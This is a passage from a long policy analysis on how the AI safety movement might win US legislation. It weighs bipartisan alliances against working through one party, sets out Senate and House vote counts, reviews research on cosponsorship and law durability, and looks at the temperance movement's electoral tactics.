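| Project Liberty Institute | — | — | — | Wants the provisions worked out further | — |

The partners agree much more in the declaration than in their own statements. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute supports all five of the declaration's headings, but its own list of eight policies is mainly about work, including worker training, limits on harmful uses of AI in the workplace, and civil rights. It has not asked for a bill on superintelligence.

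The empty column is the most surprising, because Sherman and McCoy both count on anger about data centres to bring people in, yet the declaration has no principle on them. Someone who joins over their electricity bill will find nothing about electricity in the declaration. The partners might struggle to add a principle on data centres, because unions whose members build them would have good reason to object.

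Some form of government check before release looks more promising. Bannon and Humans First have asked for one directly, the declaration includes two versions of it, and Sanders's ban would keep the most dangerous systems off the market. But this partly counts one demand twice, because Bannon's name is on the letter in which Humans First made it.

### How an alliance can come apart

Some people in the safety movement worry about what they call a "conflationary alliance", whose members use the same word in different senses and mistake this for agreement. "Pro-human" could be such a word. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, uses it to oppose what he calls a "transhumanist project" by Silicon Valley and the federal government to supplant the family. For the AFL-CIO, it has to include work, which its statement calls an essential element of human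 dignity. Safety researchers mainly use it to mean that people keep control of machines. The partners can sign a declaration without choosing between these meanings, but a bill has to define its terms, and some partners may then find that they want different things.

Humans First shows how quickly a cross-party group can become partisan, though perhaps not for that reason. In March 2026 it brought dozens of New Yorkers to a church hall to oppose the AI companies across party lines. Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon's, spoke for the right, and one of the organisers, Jeremy Ornstein, was known for his work in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump. According to Spitfire News, the organisers stressed that the group was nonpartisan, but its social media accounts were full of Trump supporters. A month later it relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under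 Amy Kremer, who had helped to organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021.

In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer called the original plan a great idea in theory. The left and right turned out to have different vocabularies and ways of working. She did not mention any dispute over policy. Money may have contributed too. Humans First had grown out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, with early funding from Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances. Some of Trump's allies therefore suspected it was a front for effective altruists. Kremer answered that the group had separated from the center before she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz.

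One group that lasted a month is weak evidence about alliances in general. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists signed a letter from Humans First asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release, which is close to what the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require of developers. The left and right could not run an organisation together, but the conservatives who remained still wanted something that many Democrats want. This suggests that the partners should stay in separate organisations, each speaking to its own side, and come together to support particular measures.

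### Whether breadth wins the wrong law

An alliance might hold together and still win a law that does little to prevent catastrophe. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, warns in Transformer that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns could become an "omnicause" and drop existential risk. Demands that draw crowds, such as data-centre moratoriums and child-safety bills, do not necessarily make good policy. Leicht also thinks a badly run popular campaign could damage two assets the movement already has, its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

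The Florida bill that Humans First supported would stop children from opening accounts with companion chatbots unless a parent agreed. That may be worth doing, though opponents of age checks and digital identification dislike it. But the bill would place no limit on a company training a far more capable model for its own engineers to use. If lawmakers passed such a bill and felt they had dealt with AI, the safety movement would have spent its effort on a measure that did not address its main worry.

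The objection is strongest for people who think only drastic measures will help, such as a strict cap on how many advanced chips a private person can own or a pause negotiated with China. No legislator will vote for such measures without understanding why AI might be dangerous enough to justify them, and an alliance that mostly talks about chatbots and electricity prices does not explain this. On this view, advocates should spend their time explaining that companies really are trying to build systems more capable than any human, and that nobody knows how to control such systems reliably.

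McCoy replies that Congress will pass some AI law anyway, and that safety advocates will have no influence over it if they stay away because the other demands are imperfect. The Seismic ranking supports him somewhat, since advocates of an issue at the bottom of the public's list have little to lose by sharing a bill. Leicht could answer that public rankings matter less for a technical subject on which officials listen to experts. Neither can prove the point yet. The alliance seems worth the risk for someone who would be satisfied with audits and incident reports, because those measures fit easily into a wider bill. Someone who thinks only an international pause is enough has more reason to hold back.

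### Agreeing only on the next bill

Brad Carson thinks supporters of regulation may have to compromise on the power to shut down a dangerous model. One middle position is a power to ask a court to block a model's release, which Senate negotiators were reportedly considering in talks that later stalled. This would be slower than an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary but harder for an official to abuse.

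The other compromise that Carson foresees, over whether a bill should also cover liability and children's chatbots, is harder for an alliance. Leaving those provisions out could drive away the parents' groups, while keeping them in gives each sceptical senator more reasons to vote no.

Defenders of the alliance reply that its members only need to agree on the next bill. Hawley and Blumenthal, who belong to different parties, can sponsor a testing requirement together. Bannon has already asked for something similar, and Sanders could support it without giving up his ban. Their quarrel over China would matter only when a bill dealt with China. The partners could support testing in one bill and child protection in another, and each group could decline to back measures it disliked.

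This reply is convincing for any single bill, but the order of the bills matters. Child-safety measures have some of the best odds in the new Congress. If one passes first, the parents' groups will have won much of what they wanted, and they may be less willing to spend another two years on audits of frontier models. Safety advocates could try to reduce this risk by asking for one federal office to handle two tasks the declaration calls for: testing chatbots for their effect on suicidal users and reviewing highly autonomous systems. Congress could create the office for chatbots and widen its remit later, although the second task would require very different experts.

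The partners could also promise in advance to support each other's bills. For example, safety groups would campaign for child protection in 2027, and parents' groups would campaign for audits afterwards. Such a promise would go well beyond the declaration, whose signatories agreed only with its spirit. The group that got its bill first would also have the least reason to keep its promise.

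## The case for working through one party

The members of an alliance have no way to make one another keep their promises. The leaders of a governing party have more control, because they decide which bill comes up next and their members all want the party to win the following election. Advocates of a one-party strategy therefore think the AI safety movement should stop trying to hold left and right together and work through the Democrats instead.

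### What a party can offer

In November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado withheld his endorsement from both candidates to lead the new Democratic majority in the Senate. He said the winner should have a "day one plan for responsible regulation" of AI and asked for a select committee on the subject. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, supported the committee. A spokeswoman for the other, Chuck Schumer, said Senate Democrats would make AI a top priority. A senator inside the party can use a vote in such a contest to bargain for a cause before anyone has written a bill, while an outside group has no vote to bargain with.

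Parties also supply government staff. Former officials of the Obama and Biden administrations have founded the American Innovation Policy Forum to develop a centre-left position on AI before 2028, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). If a Democrat wins the presidency, people like these could run the agencies that enforce an AI law. This matters for audits, which achieve little if the officials in charge don't want to find problems.

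A politician who expects an issue to win votes will work on it without much lobbying. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, predicts "enormous dividends" for the first party whose politicians can speak about AI in a "sci-fi register", according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026).

Advocates who court both parties can only ask for what the more reluctant one will accept. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group that Schumer formed recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but the Republican majorities that followed made no major push for safeguards. Trahan's tougher rewrite of the FRONTIER Act may go ahead without her Republican co-author, though writing such a bill with one party is easier than enacting it.

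The argument rests largely on Trump's hostility to regulation. If safety groups endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, as Green-Lowe advised, and Republicans follow Trump, then he in effect decides what the groups can ask for. Under a one-party strategy, he could still veto bills, but advocates would no longer have to trim their demands in advance to suit him, and they could campaign against the members of Congress who support him.

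### An early version of the argument

An effective altruist made part of this case in an online discussion about Andrew Yang, who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. Another participant had worried that people would come to see AI safety as a standard dispute between Republicans and Democrats. The effective altruist replied that this was unlikely, and that it might not be so bad if it happened.

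The writer argued that much major policy had come from partisan efforts, and that both parties can easily ignore an idea they both find agreeable. A political faction brings new supporters, who can help with legislation, small bureaucratic steps and work outside government. It can pass large measures when it has a majority and still make some progress when it doesn't. Philanthropists can carry on even if the government refuses to help, as they have on abortion and the environment.

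The writer still preferred neutrality, other things being equal, and argued only that fear of partisanship did not justify holding back from policy work. The writer also suspected that some people wanted to keep political drama out of their own surroundings. This argument supported accepting a party's help when it came. Two groups that formed in 2026 went further and set out to make AI a winning issue for Democrats.

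### Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, two Democratic operatives, launched the super PAC Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to oppose the industry-funded network Leading the Future. Guardrails Alliance had about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, and hoped to raise $15 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Thomas said the aim was to give people who feared the industry's influence a "political home" rather than to match the industry "dollar for dollar".

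Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are* sets out three tasks: publishing the donor networks behind deregulation, supporting candidates who will pass safety rules, and organising workers, parents and advocates. It describes a "big tent" of union members, parents, AI safety researchers and progressives. The list omits conservatives, although the same page describes concern about AI as "cross-partisan". Thomas was blunter, telling the New York Times (in a remark reprinted by Blavity) that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector". A Republican who wanted to regulate AI would find it hard to join on those terms.

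Tomorrow Together followed in September. Its founders are Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy for Joe Biden, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former communications director for Bernie Sanders. The group spent $4 million on its first campaign, which targeted four House Republicans in close races who had all supported a failed attempt in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. Some advertisements warned that chatbots could groom children, while others mentioned data centres, job losses and "the end of the world". The group's polling had found that bans on state AI rules were less popular than data centres. Flaherty called the campaign "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy", because he and Ganapathy wanted to show other Democrats that attacking the industry wins votes.

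The group then spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). After the election, it announced a research project, with $1.1 million in initial funding, on how to talk to voters about AI before 2028. Maddie Kriger, its chief programme officer, said it also wanted to be ready for "more and worse AI incidents" (ABC News, 2026, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*). Flaherty said that voters trusted neither party on AI when the campaign began, and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead. Tomorrow Together is trying to bring about this kind of issue ownership, which the single-issue camp fears.

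In *The AI factions*, Kate Gage (2026) of the Higher Ground Institute puts Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together in a faction she calls "AI Populists". She says their money comes from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. She traces Guardrails Alliance's funding to employees of AI companies and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, so Democratic donors presumably provide much of the funding for Tomorrow Together. She describes the groups' shared aim as making AI-industry money toxic and making Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

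She also says that populists see the problem as who controls AI, not the technology itself. That should worry anyone whose main fear is superintelligence, because a Democratic majority that shared this view could tax the AI companies, break them up and protect their workers, and still let one of the successor firms train a model that nobody could control. The safety movement would have to persuade the party that the technology itself is dangerous, as well as help it win elections.

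### Joining a party and punishing candidates

Joining a party means helping all its candidates win, including those who are weak on AI, in return for a place for AI safety in its programme. Punishing candidates means opposing those who take industry money or vote the industry's way, whatever their party. Politicians can avoid punishment by changing their behaviour, but a Republican cannot satisfy a group that wants Democrats to win.

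Tomorrow Together is close to the first model, while Guardrails Alliance mixes the two models. In October, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million of spending against three candidates backed by Leading the Future, according to Curi (2026) in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. They were two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. On the same day, Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported on a letter in which Guardrails Action threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules.

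The case of Gomez shows that the method isn't purely partisan, but opposing him carried fairly little risk for Democrats. His opponent was a democratic socialist, so his defeat would not give a Republican the seat. Florida was a harder test. Leading the Future had backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz in his primary, and Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Gage does not list Moskowitz among Guardrails Alliance's five general-election targets. The group had limited money and may have had other reasons not to target him, but he would have been an obvious choice under a rule that ignored party.

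A super PAC that punishes a few candidates hopes that others will notice. One observer told Fortune that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Donors can face pressure too. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from technology workers.

Much of this pressure falls on Democrats, because the industry has supported many of them. When the progressive group Demand Progress launched a tracker of Leading the Future's spending, the three candidates who had benefited most were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Axios reported that advocacy groups wrote to a number of Democrats in April, urging them to refuse the network's help. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* campaign, which more than 50 organisations support,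 asks politicians to pledge the same. Such a pledge works best on candidates who depend on activists and primary voters who dislike the AI industry. It does not commit them to any particular law, so a politician could refuse the money and still vote against audits.

### The same strategy on the right

Conservatives who want limits on AI can also work through one party, but theirs held the White House throughout 2025 and 2026, so they try to change the president's mind. Steve Bannon's preference for executive action fits this approach, as does the letter to Trump from more than 60 of his loyalists. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies blamed Trump's unpopular AI policy on David Sacks, then Trump's technology adviser, whose interests he called "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist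 fury* that Toscano wanted the president to listen to religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement.

Persuading Trump could work much faster than winning elections. If he changed his mind, he could sign an order within days, and Republicans in Congress could vote for a bill without defying him. But this approach depends entirely on him. Some Republicans have already distanced themselves from his position, most notably DeSantis, who many people expect to run for president again.

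The election gave Republicans another reason to reconsider. After the vote, Alliance for a Better Future, which had spent money on Republican Senate candidates, wrote a memo urging the party to win back voters' trust on AI. Observers disagree about where the group stands. Gage calls it "pro-AI" and an ally of Leading the Future, but in its launch announcement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, the group warned of the political risk of siding with Big Tech. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, was a health secretary in Virginia's last Republican administration, and its chairman, Tim Estes, runs an AI company.

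A party can try to regain trust without accepting stricter rules. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes one Republican strategist as saying that Republicans had done "a really bad job of explaining" how their policies would help ordinary Americans. Someone who sees the problem that way will want better advertisements, whereas Public First Action hopes for a change of policy. In July it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In principle, advocates on each side could work only through their own party and still end up with support in both, but they would have to avoid spending money to defeat each other's allies.

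### If half the country becomes the opposition

The main objection to working through one party is the single-issue camp's warning that Republicans will oppose AI regulation once it is seen as a Democratic cause. That could lose substantial Republican support. Guardrails Alliance cites figures in which 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats say the government has done too little about AI.

Thomas answers that Republicans had already sided with the industry, so a neutral movement would face the same opponents. Ganapathy calls AI an "80-20 issue", which would mean that many Republican voters agree with the Democrats rather than with their own party's politicians. Both replies assume that these voters will keep their opinions once AI becomes a partisan issue, whereas the single-issue camp expects them to change their minds.

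Advocates of a one-party strategy can also accept that the country is divided and argue that they need support from only part of it. They can point to labour unions and the Christian Right, which each tied themselves to one party. A party that controls a whole state government, as in California, can pass laws without the minority's votes, and in Washington 41 united senators can filibuster a preemption bill. Democrats might not stay united, however, since one of them, Trahan, helped write a preemption draft.

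A strong federal law passed with one party's votes would have to wait until at least 2029, and even then Democrats might have to abolish the filibuster for legislation. They could pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but Senate rules largely restrict such bills to taxes and spending, so they are poorly suited to requiring audits or giving the government power to halt a model.

In the meantime the party can investigate, since congressional committee chairs do not need the president's signature to demand documents. The Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey has joked that technology executives should "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Hearings could reveal how companies handle dangerous failures even if no law follows.

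Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said in November that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". A supporter of the one-party strategy would want to know which bill Cruz would vote for before softening any demands to win his support. But someone who expects dangerous AI systems before 2029 has strong reason not to alienate him.

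## Whether support from both parties helps laws pass and last

How much the movement needs Republicans like Cruz depends on how many votes a bill requires, which depends on whether Trump will sign it. Sponsors usually have to make concessions to win Republican votes, and research on Congress offers some help in judging whether those concessions are worthwhile.

### The votes Democrats need from January 2027

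Democrats, counting the independents who caucus with them, will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44. Even if they all vote together, they will need four Republican votes to end a filibuster, which takes 60 votes even when some senators are absent.

If all 100 senators vote, overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority of 67, so Democrats need 11 Republicans. If all 435 House members vote, it takes 290. On 1 December Lau and colleagues gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and Republicans 173, which leaves three unaccounted for. Democrats therefore need 28 to 31 House Republicans, depending on how many of those three seats they won.

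| Step | Votes required if everyone votes | Republicans required if Democrats are united | Share of that chamber's Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 0 | 0% |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 28 to 31 | 16% to 18% |
| Pass a bill in a state that Democrats fully control | Usually a simple majority in each chamber | 0 | 0% |

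Every Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans required. Republicans who don't want to defy Trump openly could help by missing the override vote, since only those who vote count towards the two-thirds. If *r* Republican senators vote for the override and *a* miss it, the override succeeds when 3*r* + 2*a* is at least 32. Eleven votes, 16 absences, or six votes and seven absences would each be enough.

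Four Republican senators could provide the votes to send a bill to Trump, but they probably couldn't make it law. If Trump wanted to sign an AI bill, far more than four would presumably vote for it. If only four broke with him to end a filibuster, he could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take seven more Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Some advocates of the one-party strategy might still welcome a veto, since it would give Democrats something to campaign on in 2028.

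The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, expects the prospect of a veto to stop heavy regulation, and welcomes this. It thinks a narrow bill has the best chance of becoming law, and wants any such bill to require officials to convince a judge before they shut down a model. The forecast matches Cato's preferences, but the need for Republican votes supports it, because the eleventh Republican senator to back a bill is likely to ask for more concessions than the fourth.

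Democrats gained full control of six more states in November and will hold 30 governorships. Laws they pass in those states without Republican votes would also be fairly safe from federal preemption, because 16 Democrats would have to join all 44 Republicans in the new Senate for a preemption bill to overcome a filibuster.

### Legislators who attract cosponsors from the other party

Democrats could seek Republican support from the start or only once they had a bill of their own. Committee chairs have little time, so they may favor a bill with supporters in both parties because it looks more likely to become law. But party leaders may prefer bills that excite their own members. Dennis Hastert, a Republican Speaker of the House, would bring up a bill only if most of his own party supported it.

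Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022), in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, tested these two ideas on every public bill that members of Congress introduced between 1973 and 2016. For each legislator in each two-year Congress, they calculated the average share of cosponsors from the other party across that legislator's bills. Cosponsors are members who formally add their names to a colleague's bill. For example, Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, had two bills with cosponsors in 2013 and 2014. Democrats were two of five cosponsors on one and two of three on the other, so his figure was the average of 40% and 67%, or about 53%.

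They compared this share with each member's Legislative Effectiveness Score, which measures how far a member's own bills get. According to the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Methodology*, the score covers five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the member's chamber, and becoming law. A commemorative bill, such as one that renames a building, counts once. A substantive bill counts five times, or ten times if it also drew notable coverage in the congressional press. For each stage, the center calculates the member's share of the chamber's weighted total. It then averages the five shares and multiplies the result by the number of members, so that the average score is 1. Far fewer bills become law than are introduced, so one new law raises a score much more than one new proposal.

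Members who drew a larger share of their cosponsors from the other party scored higher. A share one standard deviation higher, or about 19 percentage points, went with a score 0.08 higher in the House and 0.06 higher in the Senate, which is 6% to 8% of the average score. The pattern held for members of both the majority and minority parties, and it didn't weaken as the parties moved apart. The benefit peaked when about half of a member's cosponsors came from each party. Members well below the average share had the most to gain. In the House, a share one standard deviation below average went with a 22% lower score, while a share one standard deviation above average went with a score only 8% higher.

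These effects are modest compared with those of holding power. In the same House results, belonging to the majority party was associated with a rise of 0.79 points, about nine times the rise associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in cross-party cosponsors. Chairing a committee was associated with a rise of 2.77 points. An advocate of the one-party strategy could fairly conclude that winning elections helps a legislator's bills more than attracting Republican cosponsors does. However, the score also gives credit for bills that pass one chamber and then die, which could happen to many Democratic bills in 2027.

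The link between cosponsors and effectiveness may not be causal. Abler legislators, for example, may be better at both attracting cosponsors and passing bills. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues addressed much of this problem by comparing each legislator's record across Congresses, which removes lasting differences in talent. They also adjusted for ideology, seniority, committee posts and several other factors. These adjustments cut the estimated effect in the House by more than half, so much of the raw link had come from other causes.

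It is harder to rule out that some bills are simply easier to pass. A senator might work on rural broadband in one Congress and abortion in the next. The broadband bills would probably attract more cosponsors from the other party and also get further, even if the cosponsors made no difference. The researchers got much the same result after leaving commemorative bills out of their measure of cosponsorship, and they found a similar pattern for laws that drew press attention. These findings weaken the objection but don't remove it, because even important bills vary in how much the parties disagree about them. Legislators may also cosponsor a bill because they already expect it to pass.

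The score also does not reflect what a bill does. Suppose a senator dropped the power to halt a dangerous model from a bill, won five Republican cosponsors and passed a law that only required incident reports. The senator's score would rise by as much as if the law had kept the halt power. This hardly matters to someone who thinks reporting rules are enough, but someone who wants halt orders cannot tell from the study whether the senator made a good trade.

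The most practical finding is that legislators tend to return favours. When a member gave ten percentage points more of their cosponsorships to the other party's bills, that party's share of the cosponsors on the member's own bills rose by about three points in the House and five in the Senate. Ideology mattered less than one might expect. Some members far from the centre who gave a quarter of their cosponsorships to the other party attracted a larger share of its members than centrists who gave none. A single-issue group cannot trade favours on other subjects, but its supporters in Congress can. For example, a Democrat who wants Republican cosponsors for an AI bill could start by cosponsoring Republican bills on veterans or farming.

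Such trades work best with legislators who want to pass laws. In Vanderbilt University's *Quantifying the power of bipartisan coalitions* (2023), Harbridge-Yong notes that some members, particularly conservatives who want smaller government, can benefit when Congress does nothing. A Republican who opposes all new rules on AI companies gets what they want if every bill stalls, so they have little reason to bargain.

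### How majority parties pass their priorities

Harbridge-Yong and her colleagues studied individual legislators, but a major AI bill in 2027 would probably be a priority for the whole Democratic Party. In *Congress as Problem Solver*, Curry and Lee (2026) traced what happened to 312 party priorities from 1985 to 2024. They identified these priorities from the opening speeches of House Speakers and Senate majority leaders, and from the bills given the low numbers that leaders reserve for their most important proposals.

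Congress passed a law on 152 of them, or just under half. The majority pushed its policy through without significant support from the minority in only 14% of those cases. In 54%, it began with a strongly partisan proposal and backed down on the most disputed parts to win votes from the other side. In 33%, it sought broad support from the beginning, and in 8%, it traded some of its priorities for some of the minority's. A few laws involved more than one of these approaches.

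This complicates Green-Lowe's advice to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, because the most common route to success began with a bill that the minority opposed. Trahan could therefore advance a tougher FRONTIER Act without Obernolte and bargain with Republicans later. She would give up an advantage, however, since the existing bill already has 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. The 54% figure also doesn't show that starting with a partisan bill works better, because Curry and Lee sorted only the successes by route. If majorities usually start with partisan bills, that route could be the most common among both successes and failures.

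Majority parties rarely get most of what they want without help from the minority. The University of Maryland's *Majority Party Rules?*, which reports on an earlier version of the research, found that the majority clearly succeeded without support from the minority's members and top leaders on only ten of 254 priorities, or 4%. Curry and Lee thought this had major implications for people lobbying on divisive subjects such as climate change and immigration. AI could become one of those subjects if the parties take opposite sides on it.

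A party does better when it controls the presidency and both chambers, but perhaps by less than advocates of waiting until 2029 hope. *One Obstacle among Many* (Curry and Lee, 2022) compared how the majority party's priorities fared under unified and divided government up to 2020. The majority got most of what it wanted on 35% of its priorities under unified government and 15% under divided government. It failed completely on 43% under unified government and 51% under divided government, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Compromises were more common under divided government, at 34% compared with 22%.

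A compromise in 2027 may be worthwhile for supporters of incident reports and audits. Supporters of a ban have more reason to wait, because a party is more than twice as likely to get most of what it wants when it controls the presidency and both chambers. But Democrats would first have to win the presidency and keep both chambers, and even then they would have only a one-in-three chance of getting most of what they want. The comparison is rough, since the 69 priorities from periods of unified government ranged from taxes to farm policy.

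The filibuster stopped only about a third of the priorities that failed under unified government, or roughly ten of the 69 priorities overall. The other failures came from disagreement inside the majority party. Some bills never got out of committee, while others passed one chamber but had too little support from the same party in the other. Curry and Lee's count of filibuster failures includes bills that leaders dropped because they expected to fall short of 60 votes. They could not count ideas that leaders left off their lists because the Senate would never pass them, so the true number is probably higher.

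Even so, Democrats pursuing a one-party strategy may have to settle their own disputes over AI before the four missing Republican votes matter. In 2009 and 2010 the party held 256 House seats, almost as many as it will hold in 2027, and 59 or 60 Senate seats. It still needed Republican votes to pass a climate bill in the House, and the Senate never voted on one.

A majority that needs votes from the other party can add provisions to a bill or remove them, and Curry and Lee describe an example of each. In March 2020, Senate Republicans proposed $1 trillion in Covid relief, which Democrats called inadequate. The final package kept the Republicans' main items, added several Democratic ones and cost $2.2 trillion. When senators rewrote the rules for counting presidential electors in 2022, they left out voting rights and campaign finance, and the narrower subject helped them agree.

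Supporters of an AI bill face the same choice about whether to include rules on children's chatbots and liability. Child-safety rules might win over Republicans who care little about superintelligence, just as extra spending brought in support during the Covid talks, or they might cause new disputes about age checks and free speech. Curry and Lee know of no research on how Congress negotiates the scope of its bills, so advocates will have to ask the senators whose votes they need whether adding these rules would help.

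### What a varied lobbying coalition adds

Harbridge-Yong and colleagues also cite *Prioritized Interests*, a 2020 study by the political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz, which showed that diverse interest groups help move bills through congressional committees. A committee chair who hears from a teachers' union, a church and a group of engineers has more reason to think a bill could pass than one who hears only from engineers.

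Committee action is only the first step, though. Democratic chairs may need little persuading in 2027, but the votes their party lacks must come from Republicans, so adding another union or a well-known actor to the coalition may help little. An evangelical church or a conservative parents' group might help more, if Republican senators listen to it. A coalition can therefore be very diverse and still not influence the lawmakers it needs.

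A large and varied coalition also has to overcome the advantage of those who want nothing to change. Majority parties failed to pass any law on about half of their own top priorities, even though their leaders controlled the agenda. An outside group seeking a new law starts in a weaker position, and its opponents can block the law at any stage.

### Whether cross-party laws last longer

A law that passes can still lose its funding or its most important provisions. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked all 2,059 federal programmes that began between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programmes were often cut, changed or closed, and this happened at a higher rate when control of Congress changed parties.

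The political scientist Eric Patashnik said in a Niskanen Center interview that a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years. If that risk stayed constant, 34% to 40% of programmes would change or end within a decade. An AI safety office that opened in 2027 would therefore be most vulnerable in its first decade, when the movement expects to need it most.

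These findings fit the idea that a party protects what it helped to create, but they don't prove it. The researchers compared periods when control of Congress changed with periods when it did not, but they did not separate programmes that both parties had voted for from those that one party had passed alone. A new majority might also cut programmes it had once supported, for example to save money. And a rule that makes companies pay for audits may face different risks from a spending programme.

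Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, come closer to the question by looking at the conditions in which a law passed. They argue that divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at that time affect whether the original bargain survives. Neither condition measures cross-party support, since a law can pass under divided government with just enough votes from the president's party, or under unified government with nearly everyone's. They also count a law as changed whether later Congresses strengthened or weakened it.

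Laws that one party passes alone can be vulnerable to repeal. Curry and Lee list seven major cases since 2009 in which a party won a clear victory on a party-line vote, and at least half of them led to sustained campaigns for repeal. For example, Republicans passed a law in 2025 to dismantle clean-energy tax credits created by the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The Affordable Care Act also lost several important parts, which Scheffler (2024) attributes partly to trade-offs between passing a law and making it hard to undo.

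Seven laws are too few to show that a lack of minority-party votes caused the trouble. Parties tend to act alone on the subjects that divide them most, and laws on those subjects would attract opponents however they passed. Curry and Lee contrast two of the seven with the Covid package and the electoral-count law. Neither of these comparison laws is a good test of durability, because most of the Covid aid was temporary and the electoral-count law dates only from 2022.

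The procedure may matter as much as the number of supporters. Six of the seven laws depended on special procedures that avoid the filibuster. If one majority creates a tax credit through a budget bill, a later majority can undo it the same way, with no votes from the other party. A law that requires audits would probably need 60 votes in the Senate to pass, and repealing it would then take 60 votes too. The filibuster would protect that law from repeal equally well whether it passed unanimously or with 56 Democrats and only four Republicans.

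If Democrats abolished the filibuster in 2029 to pass an AI law, Republicans could repeal the law with simple majorities as soon as they held Congress and the presidency. State laws have a similar weakness, since the next party to control the whole state government can usually repeal them without the other party's votes.

A president can leave a law unenforced, and the filibuster cannot prevent that. If the FRONTIER Act became law, a Commerce Secretary who disliked it could never issue an emergency order. An office that tests models would also need money from Congress every year. Republicans who had voted for the law might press a Republican president to enforce it, which is a good reason to want more than the minimum of four Republican votes. No study described here measures how often lawmakers apply this kind of pressure.

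The AI safety movement would want an AI law to be updated before long. A rule that applies only to models above a certain level of computing power could miss dangerous ones within a few years, as developers learn to build equally capable models with less. Congress would then have to amend the law, and the amendment, like the original law, would need 60 votes in the Senate.

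## Causes that gathered votes in both parties

Studies of cosponsors and party priorities describe what happens inside Congress. An outside movement also needs to know how earlier movements persuaded or frightened legislators into voting with them. Temperance, woman suffrage, prison reform and AIDS relief abroad all won many votes from both parties, but they used quite different methods, and some of the results did not last.

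### How the Anti-Saloon League decided close races

By the 1890s the American temperance movement had hundreds of thousands of supporters but weak leadership. Smithsonian Magazine's article *Wayne B. Wheeler* attributes this partly to its leaders' many other interests. Frances Willard's Woman's Christian Temperance Union also campaigned for government ownership of utilities and for vegetarianism. The Prohibition Party took positions on forests and the post office. By 1908 its platform also covered labour rights, a graduated income tax and child welfare, according to the University of Illinois Library. This gave voters who wanted to close the saloons but disliked income taxes a reason not to support the party.

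The Anti-Saloon League, which began in Ohio in 1893, wanted only to abolish alcohol. It opposed third parties and ran no candidates. It backed politicians of either party who voted "dry", even those who drank, and campaigned against those who voted "wet". The "second cause" essay recommends much the same focus, but a far less aggressive approach to elections.

Wayne Wheeler, the League's chief strategist, told the journalist Lincoln Steffens, "I do it the way the bosses do it, with minorities." If an incumbent would normally win by 52% to 48%, and 3% of voters switch to his opponent, he loses by 49% to 51%. Each switch takes one vote from him and gives one to his rival, so the group only has to be slightly larger than half his expected margin. If its members stay at home instead, the group has to be larger than the whole margin. The League's 3% could therefore decide a close race between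 two candidates, even though it would be only 3% of the vote in a referendum on alcohol.

This balance-of-power tactic works only if enough voters care more about the issue than about their party, and politicians believe those voters will reward as well as punish them. It also helps if the other side is less organised. The League found its voters through churches and faced what Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011) calls a weak and disorganised opposition. The AI safety movement probably has no such bloc of voters, since existential risk came last in the Seismic Foundation's ranking of public concerns about AI.

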